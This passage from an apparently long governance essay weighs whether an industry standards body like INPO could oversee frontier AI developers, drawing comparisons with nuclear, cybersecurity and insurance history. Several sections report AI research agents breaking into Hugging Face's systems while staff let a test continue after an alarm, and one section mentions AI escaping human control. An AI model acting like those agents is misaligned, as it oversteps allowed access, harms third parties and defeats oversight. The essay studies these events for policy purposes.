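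The Hugging Face break-in did not prompt Hassabis's essay either. He published it a week before OpenAI admitted its role, and he mentioned cybersecurity threats only in general terms. The break-ins probably did affect the plan that followed. The talks produced it between mid-July and late September, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were disclosing one incident after another. The planned authority would also set standards for reporting incidents, which Hassabis had not proposed in July.

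Fear of legislation is harder to judge, though the companies had reason to expect some kind of government action. Amodei had called for a federal agency, and the White House was considering a body of its own. In August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and attorneys general in other states told the company to preserve its documents. Members of Congress were proposing new rules, and in September they proposed the first of two federal boards to investigate incidents.

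However, the companies began by asking for federal oversight, which they would hardly have done if they had only wanted to avoid regulation. OpenAI also supported the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require frontier developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. And the three companies continued with their plan after the executive order stalled, when Trump was calling warnings about AI "hoaxes" and the threat of federal rules had, if anything, weakened. They may have had in mind regulation by a later Congress, the states or foreign governments. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI.

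The dates best support the explanation that Hassabis's essay started the talks and the break-ins then made them more urgent. The dates cannot show whether the companies also hoped to influence future laws by writing the first standards themselves.

### Inspection and sanctions

The plan is easier to judge beside the five features that made INPO effective:

| Feature of INPO | Hassabis's proposal, July | Standards Authority, as reported in September | Joint Commitment |
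|---|---|---|---|
| All firms belong | Any developer of a frontier model, at first voluntarily | Three founders; wider membership uncertain | Six signatories, none of them Chinese |
| Detailed standards | Tests of models, revised perhaps every quarter | Planned for testing, incident reports and auditors | One page of general commitments |
| Inspection by outsiders | The body tests each model, with help from federal laboratories | Auditors certified by the authority; their powers are undecided | Independent audits |
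| Results reach top management | Not covered | No arrangement announced | Oversight by each company's board |
| Real sanction | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | Not set out | None |

As planned, the Standards Authority would go further than the Cybersecurity Tech Accord or the information-sharing centres, because it would have written standards and outside auditors. But if each developer could choose and pay its own auditors, they would have the same reason to be lenient as the laboratories that tested security products under the Common Criteria. INPO avoids this problem by sending its own teams.

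What the auditors would examine also matters. Hassabis wanted to test models shortly before release, but the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. A review in the last 30 days before release would have come too late or not happened at all. Inspectors of the kind INPO sends would have looked at how OpenAI ran its tests, and might have asked why staff let one continue after an alarm. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed controls on training, internal use and containment among the gaps that the government should fill.

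Amodei's call in September came closer to this kind of inspection. He wanted outside teams to have "employee-like access" to AI companies to check whether they were keeping their safety commitments. These teams would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Musk suggested that developers, including several Chinese ones, test one another's models. Unlike the utilities that lend INPO their staff, AI developers compete fiercely, so they have even more reason than the oil companies had to worry about revealing secrets to rivals.

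*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) raises further difficulties. Outside evaluators now see a model only if its developer agrees, usually under a confidentiality agreement. A body with early access to every frontier model would also be an obvious target for spies. There is no settled science of testing these models, and a model may change after it passes. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, could compare a nuclear plant with the best-run plants in the country.

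The founders have not said what would happen to a developer that failed an audit or ignored the results. FINRA can punish brokers because the law makes them belong to it to stay in business. INPO has no such law behind it but can rely on NEIL, the utilities' insurer, and on the NRC. Without backing from the SEC or another regulator, the Standards Authority would copy FINRA's funding and rule-writing but not the legal requirement that gives FINRA its power.

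Expulsion would have little effect if a developer could continue to sell its models. An insurer, a large customer or a supplier of computer chips could give developers a reason to remain members by refusing to deal with companies outside the authority. Nvidia, the leading chip supplier, signed the Joint Commitment but seems unlikely to refuse such sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called talk of AI destroying humanity "irresponsible" two weeks earlier.

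Membership could be a problem too. Meta opposes the authority, and a careless developer outside it could still damage the reputation of those inside. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The companies might also need a law to protect them from competition claims, according to Journal du Net's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google DeepMind travaillent à la création d'un organe* (2026). A joint decision to slow development would be especially exposed to such claims, because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they produce.

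### The case for self-regulation and its critics

The companies' best argument is that they have the people and the money. Hassabis wrote that large-scale testing needs first-rate specialists and a great deal of computing power, and that the tests would have to change as quickly as the models. INPO's success partly supports him. A voluntary body could also start work soon. The federal office that tests AI models, by contrast, lost its director in July after about three months, and Kahn reported that it was thought to have lost influence in disputes within the administration.

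Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that self-regulation is not enough to make AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. A company may sincerely want safe models and still release one early because a competitor is about to do so. Hassabis himself described the industry as locked in an intense commercial and geopolitical race. That is a reason to want common rules, but also to doubt that companies will enforce them on themselves.

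FINRA's record gives critics more specific grounds for doubt. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. His complaint closely matches the one about payment-card fines. SLCG, a consulting firm, found that FINRA labeled no brokerages "restricted" in the first year it could apply that label to high-risk firms, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes, so it is not neutral. If FINRA has trouble disciplining large members despite its legal powers, a body without such powers will probably have more.

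Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now leads a non-profit safety organisation, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary rules, but wanted a clear timetable for making them compulsory and independent audits of whether companies met them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators can find faults but cannot make companies correct them. She warned that unless companies are required to do so, the process could become a "checkbox exercise". INPO, by contrast, requires an action plan for each problem it reports.

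The specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools, but would use only money from outside the industry to fund the people who decide what counts as safe. This would protect the standards from the companies' influence, but it would also give up some of INPO's strength. INPO's standards were stricter than the government's even though utilities paid for them, but the NRC could close the utilities' plants. If an American AI developer failed the Standards Authority's audit, no regulator would have a comparable general power to stop its work.

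## Whether scattered, recurring AI harms can do what one disaster did

The three AI companies began planning their standards body before any AI accident had killed large numbers of people. The nuclear utilities acted only after Three Mile Island, and decades of cyber incidents did not lead to a similar body across cybersecurity. So far, AI harms have looked more like the cyber incidents, with separate frauds, break-ins and personal injuries. If that continues, the plan may lose momentum before anyone has inspected a developer.

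### Five conditions for a founding disaster

The argument for expecting this outcome starts with five features of Three Mile Island that help explain why INPO followed:

1. The accident was a datable event. Every utility learned of it within days, which gave executives an obvious moment to meet.
2. Blame fell on the industry. The Kemeny Commission criticised training and management, and other utilities could have the same weaknesses.
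3. Every nuclear firm felt losses, because the NRC became stricter with all of them.
4. The firms were few enough to act together. Only 64 companies could join INPO, and they seldom competed for customers.
5. The threat of regulation was believable. The NRC could already shut reactors, and the utilities expected harsher rules if they did nothing.

An ordinary data breach meets few of these conditions. The victim can blame a hacker, competitors lose little and may even gain customers, and the next victim is probably in another industry. For years, Congress also showed it would not impose general rules. Scattered AI harms could lack the same conditions. A fraud committed with a chatbot's help and an injury to a single user have different victims and culprits, and neither gives the heads of all the AI companies a reason to meet. If this argument is right, such harms will lead to pledges and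 government orders, as cyber incidents did, but not to an industry safety institute.

The list of conditions comes from examining one success, Three Mile Island, with hindsight, so that case was bound to meet them all. The conditions are also not strictly necessary. For example, browser makers police certificate authorities without needing those authorities to agree among themselves. The list is more useful for comparing incidents that did not lead to an institute.

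### How the incidents compare

| Incident | Datable event | Blame on the industry | Losses felt by every firm | Few enough firms | Believable threat of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
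| AI break-ins, 2026 | Partly | Yes | Not yet | Yes | Partly |

The entries for SolarWinds are the most debatable. The public learned of the attack in December 2020, but the hackers had been inside the company since 2019. The government blamed Russia but also wrote new rules for all its software suppliers. Those rules put some burden on other software makers, but SAFECode's members did not find it especially heavy, and the rules applied only to sales to the government. There are thousands of software makers, though Microsoft and a few other large ones could have started an industry body by themselves.

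The Colonial Pipeline attack fits the argument least well. It happened on a clear date, the industry had a manageable number of similar operators, and the regulator acted within three weeks, but the pipeline companies did not found a safety institute. One explanation is that the other two conditions were too weak. Criminals took much of the blame, although Colonial had left an old account open, and other operators received new orders but did not lose customers. The speed of the government's orders is a weaker explanation, because the NRC also acted within weeks in 1979 and the utilities still founded INPO.

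The AI break-ins began in May 2026, and developers disclosed them one at a time over the summer, so they have no single date. Blame is clearer, because no outside attacker sent the agents. It also doesn't rest only on OpenAI's account. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) notes that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' attack. Australia is planning a law and members of Congress have introduced bills, but the White House dropped its draft order. The break-ins mainly lack a loss that every developer has felt. No one has shown that customers left Google or Anthropic because of what OpenAI's agents did.

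### Many small harms instead of one large one

In purely financial terms, it should not matter whether losses come all at once or in small amounts. In the earlier example of eleven firms, rare accidents with a spillover loss of $30 million cost each firm an average of $8 million a year, and inspection that halved the risk saved it $4 million for a fee of $2 million. Suppose each firm instead has two small incidents a year, which cost it $1 million each and cost every rival $300,000:

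yearly loss per firm = 2 × $1 million + 20 × $0.3 million = $8 million

Inspection that halved the number of incidents would again save $4 million. The firms would also learn sooner whether the inspection worked, because they would have 22 incidents a year to count instead of about one accident every five years.

In practice, a loss of $300,000 is unlikely to get a chief executive's attention, and small incidents may not hurt rivals. If they do not, each firm loses only $2 million a year, inspection saves it $1 million, and the firms are better off without inspection.

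Trout gives a reason to expect this in AI. Customers can see many everyday faults. Public rankings compare how often models invent facts, for example, and reviewers report which models write unreliable code. Developers that fix such faults win customers from those that don't, so competition should reduce the faults without a joint body. Competition does much less to prevent rare catastrophes, because customers cannot see that a developer has avoided one. The most frequent harms may therefore damage one brand at a time, while a harm that could damage every brand has not yet happened.

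Trout allows for exceptions. Most users do not know how companies use their data, and businesses find it hard to predict what a complex AI system will do once they rely on it. Customers who cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one may come to distrust both.

### The case that AI is different

AI has some advantages that cybersecurity lacked. Three companies are planning the Standards Authority and six signed the Joint Commitment, whereas INPO began with 54 paying members. The developers do similar work, so their staff could understand one another's mistakes.

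AI companies may also share a reputation. In an October 2026 opinion article, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj writes that the largest AI firms increasingly understand that they are "hostages of one another". He cites the break-in at the Australian health website and asks whether the companies can act before they lose credibility and face legal consequences.

Bhardwaj argues that if one AI company pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel compelled to follow. This part of the explanation differs from Rees's account of nuclear power, in which utilities had a reason to raise a careless operator's standards because they feared that its accident would hurt them too. A developer that fears falling behind a careless rival has a reason to lower its own standards. AI companies probably feel both pressures, and the pressure to lower standards could be stronger.

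Trout focuses on reputation. He expects that an "AI Three Mile Island" would bring a public and regulatory backlash against every developer, and perhaps a collapse in the industry's growth. He writes that nuclear companies acted on the same fear when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer. As damaging facts about both companies began to come out, other plant owners pressed them to settle. A nuclear accident can also hurt companies on another continent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, points out that Germany went on to close all 17 of its nuclear plants after Fukushima. Trout admits that there is no direct evidence for AI, because no such accident has occurred.

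Even well-meaning developers have a reason to check one another's judgement. Each may misjudge whether a powerful model is safe to release, and one mistake could be enough to cause a disaster. If each developer had an independent 5 per cent chance of making such a mistake, the chance that at least one would make it would be about 23 per cent with five developers and about 64 per cent with 20. Trout calls this problem the unilateralist's curse, a term from philosophy.

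Some researchers are hopeful that AI can borrow from nuclear safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such work, calls the research on domestic safety regulation "quite optimistic". But much of what these researchers want to borrow, such as incident reporting and liability rules, came from governments rather than the nuclear industry.

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) is more cautious. It argues that other fields built trust over decades, usually with a major event to speed them up, and that AI will have to manage without either. It suggests that transparency might greatly improve coordination even without legal commitments. Cybersecurity's history gives this only limited support. ISACs have passed warnings between companies since 1999 without raising their members' standards. Public records did help improve web certificates,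 but browser makers were ready to punish the failures those records revealed.

### What could stop the developers

The clearest difference from nuclear power is who bears the damage. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, had to rebuild the systems that OpenAI's agents had broken into. People who lose money to an AI-assisted fraud or receive dangerous advice from a chatbot also bear most of the harm unless they can win compensation. Developers have less reason to inspect one another when the losses fall on neither them nor their competitors.

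Blame may also pass to someone else. The developers could not blame an attacker for the break-ins of 2026, but they can when a criminal uses a model. Sometimes nobody will know that AI was involved. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who uses AI to find a software flaw and write malicious code. The victim sees an ordinary cyberattack, so nobody counts the case as an AI harm.

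The law could hold developers partly responsible. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. They think AI companies should likewise be liable for misuse of their systems. They also argue that voluntary standards can influence American courts, which consider what a reasonable company would have done, not only what most companies do. In 1932 a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none.

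If courts took the same view of AI, a developer that ignored the Standards Authority's rules could find it harder to defend itself against a lawsuit. The authority would then have a sanction that its founders have not given it. The founders would also have a reason to keep the rules vague, because their own lapses could count against them too.

Foreign competitors are a harder problem. INPO could cover every American nuclear plant because a foreign utility could not easily bring in a reactor and sell electricity, but a foreign AI developer can reach American customers over the internet. None of the companies that signed the Joint Commitment is Chinese, and members that accept costly inspections may fear losing business to developers that do not. That worry could weaken the standards even if no member leaves.

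Several of the developers founded a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Trout calls it a possible "germ" of an INPO but thinks it has a very long way to go. The Standards Authority could also end up publishing advice and exchanging warnings, as the ISACs did. That would be useful, but it would not send inspectors into a company that was ignoring its own alarms.

### Could an insurer take the place of a disaster?

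An insurer adds up many separate losses and charges companies for them every year, so in principle it could make executives care about scattered harms they would ignore one at a time. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that the history of cyber insurance makes this unlikely.

In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss expanding the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would use their claims data to learn which defences worked, then charge less to customers who adopted them. The market grew, but insurers set prices crudely and did not verify customers' answers to their questionnaires, so better security often brought no discount.

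Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still, because there are few records of past losses, the technology changes quickly, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. Insurers that want customers will also be reluctant to pay for detailed inspections. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving car crashes, which are visible and may become frequent enough to measure. For most other risks, they want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests now. They note that California passed the first American law on reporting data breaches in 2002, and that Congress took another 20 years to pass a general law on reporting cyber incidents.

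Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, accepts much of this criticism but draws a different conclusion. He points out that some cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously. Testers can also attack an AI model cheaply to find its weaknesses, which nobody could do with a nuclear plant. Even crudely set premiums may restrain developers somewhat, because a company pays more as it expands its use of a risky technology.

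Trout prefers a mutual insurer that the AI developers own, as the utilities own NEIL. A law would require only the leading developers to each buy perhaps $2 billion or more of cover against specific catastrophes. They could not insure themselves through subsidiaries, the way some large technology companies do. Developers could lend engineers to the mutual, much as utilities lend staff to INPO. If they failed to set it up, the government could make insurance companies create a joint insurer, whose cover would probably cost more. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, though he says he finished the research before he joined.

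Trout's best evidence that insurers can judge rare disasters comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from insurance premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once every 400 years of reactor operation. A government study had estimated once every 20,000 years. According to Trout, later analysis of actual events showed that the insurers had been closer. This is impressive, though a high premium can also reflect caution or a wish for profit.

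Trout's evidence from cyber insurance is less reassuring. NotPetya caused about $3 billion in insured losses, but in 2017 claims came to only 32.4 per cent of cyber premiums, less than in earlier years. That percentage leaves out losses under other kinds of policy, such as Merck's property insurance. Trout takes the low percentage as a sign that insurers had priced the risk well, but the resulting profits also gave them little reason to demand more of their customers.

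The two sides are partly describing different markets. Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence comes from insurers that compete for thousands of very different customers, while Trout wants one insurer for a few similar companies. NEIL shows that such an arrangement can work, but the utilities created it only after Three Mile Island. Before the accident, another insurer already covered their liability to the public. In 1975 Congress had also required all nuclear operators to share the cost of a major accident at any plant, with payment due only after the accident. Trout acknowledges that this shared liability did not lead them to create a safety body, but he hopes that premiums paid in advance would have a stronger effect.

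A mutual would do little about scattered harms. Trout would limit the compulsory insurance to catastrophes, and he concedes that regulation through insurance "always struggles with diffuse harms". Ordinary insurers, meanwhile, are withdrawing from AI coverage. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from CSIS, another Washington think tank, cites an April report that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. These exclusions could make businesses more careful about using AI and lead them to ask developers for safer products, but developers cannot learn from an exclusion what to improve.

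### Does the size of the disaster matter?

Deaths and financial losses are both poor guides to whether an industry will organise. Three Mile Island killed nobody but led to INPO, while the Bhopal leak killed thousands and led to Responsible Care, a much weaker programme. NotPetya may have cost $10 billion, but it did not lead to an industry body that inspects its members.

Three Mile Island was still a large event in the sense that part of a reactor core had melted and people could easily imagine a worse accident at another plant. The utilities reacted more to that fear, and to what regulators might do about it, than to the physical harm. An AI incident could have a similar effect without killing anyone if it convinced the public that every developer had the same dangerous weakness.

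*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model to question whether such a warning would slow the race to build human-level AI. In the model, a disaster costs a developer the same whether it is leading or following. When the developer compares the two positions, the cost appears on both sides and cancels out:

(gain from leading − cost of disaster) − (gain from following − cost of disaster) = gain from leading − gain from following

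A frightening accident may convince everyone that a disaster would do more harm than they had thought, but it does not make leading the race less attractive. It could even speed up the race if each developer believes its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's. The accident changes developers' behaviour only if it is severe enough that governments impose new penalties or developers agree to share their gains.

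This result depends on the winner taking almost everything. The nuclear utilities were not in such a race, and AI companies may not be either if several can stay profitable. But the model fits the table in one respect. Colonial Pipeline and SolarWinds led to new obligations mainly because the government acted, while after NotPetya, which cost far more, most American companies could carry on as before. Severity seems to matter mainly when it prompts someone with power to make carelessness more expensive.

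### If no single event ever comes

People who wait for an AI disaster to force change assume that it will be sudden and easy to recognise. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) questions this assumption for risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It distinguishes decisive risks, which involve an abrupt, large-scale catastrophe such as a superintelligent system escaping human control, from accumulative risks, which build up through smaller disruptions. These disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

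Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with an imagined world in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, automation has destroyed many jobs, and governments watch their citizens closely. Criminals break into household devices, and breaches that first looked isolated turn out to be part of a general loss of security. This thought experiment does not show that such a collapse is likely. Kasirzadeh compares its structure to that of climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total does serious damage.

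If harm accumulates in this way, a disaster that prompts people to found an institute may come too late or not at all. The final shock could be fairly small and unrelated to AI, so people could easily blame the wrong thing. By then, an institute could do little to restore what had been lost. Computer security has the same problem with much lower stakes. Security problems have cost society money since the 1980s, and the long wait for a "cyber Pearl Harbor" made each ordinary loss look less important.

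Scattered harms have sometimes led to inspection without a single major disaster. Industrial machinery killed and injured workers one or a few at a time. In the 1910s, American laws made employers liable for these injuries without requiring proof of negligence. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, according to Trout. He may give insurers too much credit, since technology and working practices were changing anyway. Still, this is the best counterexample to the idea that only a major disaster can make companies accept outside inspection. Because the law made each employer pay for its own accidents, employers had a reason to improve safety even if they did not care about accidents at other companies.

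AI harms would be harder to treat this way. An injured worker had a known employer and usually a clear date of injury. A fraud victim may not know whether the criminal used AI, let alone which company's model. Self-driving cars are closer to factory machines, and liability may work better for them.

Better rules for reporting incidents could make up for some of this difference. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the European Union's rules for computer failures in finance, under which firms count related incidents with the same root cause together when judging how serious they are. A similar rule for AI could treat a hundred minor failures of one model as a single event with a date and a responsible company, but someone would have to collect the reports.

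*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes counting some events as incidents even if they cause no harm, as nuclear power and aviation already do with some near misses. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to explain why it did not threaten national security. Any later event that weakened this explanation would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to the government within 24 hours. The government could then make all the relevant developers correct the same weakness. But the proposal covers only models that the public can already use, so it would not have covered the research model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.
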